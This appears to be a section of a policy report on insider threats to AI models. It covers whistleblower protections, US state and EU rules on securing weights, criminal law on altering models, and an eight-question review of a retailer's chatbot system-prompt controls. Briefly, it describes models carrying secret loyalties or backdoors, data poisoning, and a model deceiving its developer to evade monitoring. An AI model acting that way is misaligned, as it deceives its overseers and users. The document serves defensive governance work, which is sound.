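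Company policies have been weak on this point. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that in October 2024 OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, after a row over agreements that seemed to require staff to ask permission before approaching regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to prevent such reports. Under the policy, reports go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and those who leave may lose valuable future payouts, so an engineer has good reason to stay silent.

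Theranos shows why it helps to be able to report problems outside the company. Theranos had lawyers pursue former employees who questioned its blood tests. One of them, Erika Cheung, wrote to a federal regulator, whose inspectors then found serious faults in the laboratory. AI workers now have a similar option in New York, where the Attorney General has opened a confidential portal for reports of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

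A portal can keep a whistleblower's name confidential, but it does not by itself protect them if their employer works out who they are. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid retaliation against AI companies' current and former employees and independent contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, and that it was still pending in early November.

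Even if the bill passes, it may not cover reports of every secret change by a leader. According to Legal 500, it protects reports of security lapses that could let outsiders steal or hack AI technology, of breaches of federal AI-related law, and of failures to deal with a specific danger to the public. An engineer's report of a political slant in the chief executive's favour might not fit any of these categories. A rule written for this problem would also protect reports of undisclosed changes that favour a particular person.

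### How an insider programme can silence staff

To a security team, a whistleblower can look like a thief. Both open documents they don't normally need, keep copies and contact people outside the company. Monitoring software that flags thieves will also flag whistleblowers, and a leader with something to hide can use it to identify them.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whistleblowing from a careless leak. In 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, quotes OpenAI as saying that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Critics, including the congressman Greg Casar, accused the company of punishing whistleblowers. OpenAI did not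 say what the information was or who received it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the researchers exposed a danger or carelessly gave away a secret.

OpenAI's explanation would be stronger if staff had a procedure for reporting problems that did not depend on the company's lawyers. Companies have an interest in confidentiality, since an employee who sends a rival the details of a data filter could make the next poisoning attack easier. A workable rule would protect reports to bodies that can keep them confidential, such as a regulator or an independent auditor, and limit those reports to what the recipient needs to understand the problem. It should not protect someone who publishes a model's weights.

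Three more rules would make an insider programme harder to abuse. The company should bar the security team from searching its logs for the source of a protected report. If the company wants to dismiss someone who made such a report in the past year, independent directors should first review the evidence. The programme should monitor executives' accounts as it does everyone else's, and send any alerts about them to the board.

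Attackers could also exploit a reporting route by posing as a regulator or a safety group and inviting worried staff to send documents. The company should therefore publish a list of approved recipients and their contact details, which employees can check without telling anyone. Someone who wants to report the chief executive can then ring the regulator on the listed number instead of relying on contact details in a message that may be fake.

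## What the law and outside reviewers ask for

An employee who reports a secret change to a regulator has a stronger case if the change broke a rule. Three US states and the European Union now ask the largest AI developers to address the risk from insiders. Their rules don't cover firms that only run a chatbot on someone else's model, and they mostly let developers decide how strict to be.

### California's published framework

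The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" and catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models.

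The clause on weights is unusual because it covers both insiders and alteration. But of the ten change points in the inventory, it names only stored weights, and it protects those only until release. It does not cover edits to a system prompt. Poisoned training data is a harder case because it changes the weights through a training run that the company authorised. A court would have to decide whether that counts as unauthorised modification.

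Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. A large developer that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about following it, risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in this group. Because the law holds developers to their own commitments, it also gives cautious ones a reason to promise little.

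Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Tampering with weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Purely financial damage counts only if it exceeds $1 billion and arises in certain ways, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The May 2025 edit to Grok would not have qualified, since it changed no weights and injured nobody. A model with a secret loyalty might qualify without hurting anyone if it deceived its developer to get round monitoring in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

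### New York's shorter deadline and Illinois's audits

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of this, including the clause on unreleased weights. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The 72 hours begin when they have good reason to believe one has occurred, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying a formal finding. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An amendment cut them from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

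A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can write rules for it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department investigated the 2020 Twitter takeover, so it has some experience with phone scams that target employees. Privately held developers must also tell the office who owns 5% or more of them. An examiner checking a model for a secret loyalty could use those names as a first list of people the model might favour.

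Neither state has a clear way yet to check that a developer follows its own framework, the law firm Akerman observes. Illinois tried to close this gap in July 2026 with SB 315, the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, repeats the clause on unreleased weights. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out how the annual audits will work from 1 January 2028:

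- The auditor needs proven competence, including access to people who understand the safety of advanced models.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.
- The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying and insist that the auditor read them on its premises.
- The auditor's report covers departures from the law and assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.
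- The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

The question about senior staff is useful because a head of security whom the chief executive can overrule has little authority. The audit's main weakness is that it checks compliance with the law, which largely means compliance with the developer's own plan. If the plan does not mention the system prompt, an auditor could approve a company where one engineer can rewrite that prompt. It is also unclear whether the ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, as Enron's auditor did.

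### The European code and federal measures

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models binds only companies that sign it, but developers that don't sign must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 4.4, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, requires signatories to "protect against insider threats", including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. Signatories must also describe to the European AI Office all the security measures they have in place. The duty to protect goes further than the American duty to publish a plan, because a signatory that honestly described weak safeguards would still have broken its commitment.

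| Law or code | Whom it binds | What it asks about insiders | Minimum protection | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models; most duties start at $500 million in revenue | A published plan for securing unreleased weights | None; the developer must follow its plan | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same | None; the developer must follow its plan | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
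| Illinois SB 315 | The same, if the model has a link to Illinois | The same, with a yearly audit from 2028 | None; the auditor checks compliance | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Protection against insider threats | A general duty to protect | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The US federal government has hesitated to impose detailed rules. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. California could still penalize a large developer that promised in its California framework to take part and then broke that promise. If the federal government later adopts stricter requirements, Illinois could let developers follow those instead of its own, as long as the state's emergency agency judges the two substantially equivalent.

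Banerjee and Aarne would also begin with voluntary measures. They want NIST to write concrete technical guidance on protecting AI systems throughout development. They also want the government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test developers' infrastructure and private security firms try to poison the developers' models. These exercises would show whether a safeguard stops an attacker, which an auditor cannot learn from reading a plan.

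### What evidence a developer should give

The state laws give little detail about what a report on internal risks should contain. Delaney and colleagues wrote their April 2026 guide to fill that gap, with one format for California, New York and the EU. A developer would report every three months, and also within 14 days if something seriously undermined its earlier case for safety. Each report would include the strongest arguments against the developer's own conclusions and explain any evidence left out.

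The section on insiders follows the scheme of means, motive and opportunity.

| Part | Evidence the guide asks for | Weakness when the worry is alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Experiments on whether internal models help experts build weapons more than public models do; whether the models refuse harmful requests from staff | Concerns what an insider can do with a model, and hardly touches what they can do to it |
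| Motive | Background checks for high-risk jobs; breaches of security rules, malicious or not; how many people the company flagged | A low number of flagged people may mean honest staff or poor detection |
| Opportunity | Numbers of employees and contractors who can query, fine-tune or reach the weights of a model; logging; approval rules; attack tests that imitate insiders | The suggested access levels leave out people who can edit prompts, training data or graders |

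The guide judges a model by how much risk it adds to what public models already pose. This makes sense for misuse, because a spy gains little from an internal model that is no better than one anybody can buy. It doesn't suit alteration, because a backdoor in a bank's coding assistant puts the bank at risk no matter what other assistants are available.

The guide's questions on social engineering cover whether staff receive training and whether they can report in confidence that someone has approached them. In the San Diego trial, trained employees clicked on fake emails almost as often as untrained ones, so knowing that staff are trained is little evidence that they would resist an attack. A regulator would learn more from a test in which someone calls the help desk ten times, pretending to be an engineer who has lost a phone, and counts how often staff reset the engineer's access. The guide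 calls for attack tests that imitate insiders, which could include this one, and developers would do well to include it.

### How much to tell the public

Delaney and colleagues want the insider section to go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider who read the details of access rules, monitoring and vetting would know what to avoid. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of attack tests.

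The argument for secrecy is strong for details such as which accounts trigger an alert, but weaker for totals. If a developer announced that 14 people could each change its chatbot's instructions alone, an attacker would learn very little without their names, while customers and journalists could ask why the number was not zero, and ask again a year later. The developer could publish the date of its last attack test, and whether the testers got through, with similarly little risk once it had repaired the fault.

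Secrecy also makes scrutiny depend on the regulator. Delaney and colleagues concede that reports are only as valuable as the regulator's ability to assess them, and a small regulator could easily file away an annex that none of its staff have the skill to challenge. California and New York both exempt these submissions from public-records requests, though each state will publish anonymised yearly summaries of incidents, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

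SB 53's rule for redactions is a reasonable compromise. A developer may redact parts of its published framework to protect its security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. If the same rule applied to the insider annex, outsiders would be able to see that it has a section on contractors, for example. The public version could give the totals and test dates, and the annex could contain the rest.

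### Criminal law and the person who makes the change

The state laws punish companies, but an individual who alters a model faces ordinary criminal law, which legislators wrote mostly to address theft and hacking.

The US Economic Espionage Act, under which a jury convicted Linwei Ding, has two main offences. Both cover altering a trade secret without authorisation as well as copying it, and unreleased weights are very probably a trade secret. The espionage offence requires the person to intend or know that their actions will benefit a foreign government. The other instead requires an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. An engineer who spoils a model out of spite has no such intent. This supports Banerjee and Aarne's view that the Act clearly applies only where a foreign government is involved.

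That leaves the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which they consider untested against an authorised employee who subverts a model. The Supreme Court narrowed part of it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, which he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to open those records and his purpose did not matter under the Act.

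On that reasoning, Dana would not exceed her access by opening the retailer's system prompt, even if a rival had bribed her. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a written policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier can. A company would therefore have a clearer case against someone who bypassed a technical block on unapproved edits than against someone who only broke a handbook rule forbidding them.

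A separate offence in the same statute, which *Van Buren* did not concern, fits alteration better. It applies to anyone who intentionally causes damage without authorisation by sending a program, code or command to a computer. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of data, a program or a system. The authorisation in question is permission to do the damage, so permission to log in is not a defence by itself. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had sabotaged his employer's systems, even though his job included deleting files. In 2025, another court sentenced the software developer Davis Lu to four years in prison for planting code that locked colleagues out when his employer disabled his account.

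Neither case involved an AI model, but an employee who wrecked a training run would be doing much the same thing as these two men. It is less certain that the law covers subversion, because a model given a slight political slant runs as well as before, and a defence lawyer could argue that the change impaired nothing. It is therefore fair to call the law on subversion "untested", but the word makes the law on plain sabotage sound weaker than it is.

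The offence also requires intent to cause damage. A contractor who pastes in the wrong text by accident does not have that intent, and neither does Dana if a stranger persuades her that the supplier needs a new sentence in the prompt. In Dana's case, prosecutors would have to find the stranger, who may be abroad.

### A review of the retailer

None of the state laws would require the retailer to do anything about its shopping assistant. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that the Illinois law is not aimed at the AI tools most businesses build or customise. The retailer's board, an insurer or a large business customer would have to ask for a review. A competent reviewer could do most of it in a day by asking eight questions.

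| Question | Answer that should worry the reviewer | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the system prompt alone? | "Two people", when the permission settings show eight | Nobody, except to restore the last approved version |
| Can one person raise the refund limit and also tell the assistant to grant every refund? | "Yes, but we trust them" | No, and a person checks every refund above $50 |
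| How would you learn of an unapproved edit? | "Customers would complain" | A program compares the running prompt with the approved one every minute |
| What does the help desk do if someone claiming to be Dana has lost her login? | Asks for her date of birth and resets it | Rings her on the number already on file |
| When did someone last use an employee's login to try to get past the controls? | "Never" | Within the past year, with a written result |
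| How long does it take to restore an old prompt? | "A few minutes, we think" | A time measured in a rehearsal |
| Who at the supplier can change the model? | "We haven't asked" | The supplier's figures, or its refusal on record and daily test questions |
| Who could stop the chief executive from ordering a hidden promotion? | "Nobody" | A named director, and a supplier whose terms forbid it |

A bad answer to any of the first three questions should fail the retailer outright, because one person could then do serious harm and customers might be the first to notice. For the other five, it is reasonable to give the retailer a deadline of, say, three months to fix any problems. An honest "we don't know" is better than a confident wrong number, which suggests that nobody has looked at the settings.

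The reviewer should also see proof, which for the first question means asking one of the platform engineers to try adding a harmless word to the live prompt without telling a colleague. The retailer would have failed this test at its first inventory, and again after cutting the number of people with access from eight to four. It would pass only once the live system rejected any prompt that a second person had not approved.
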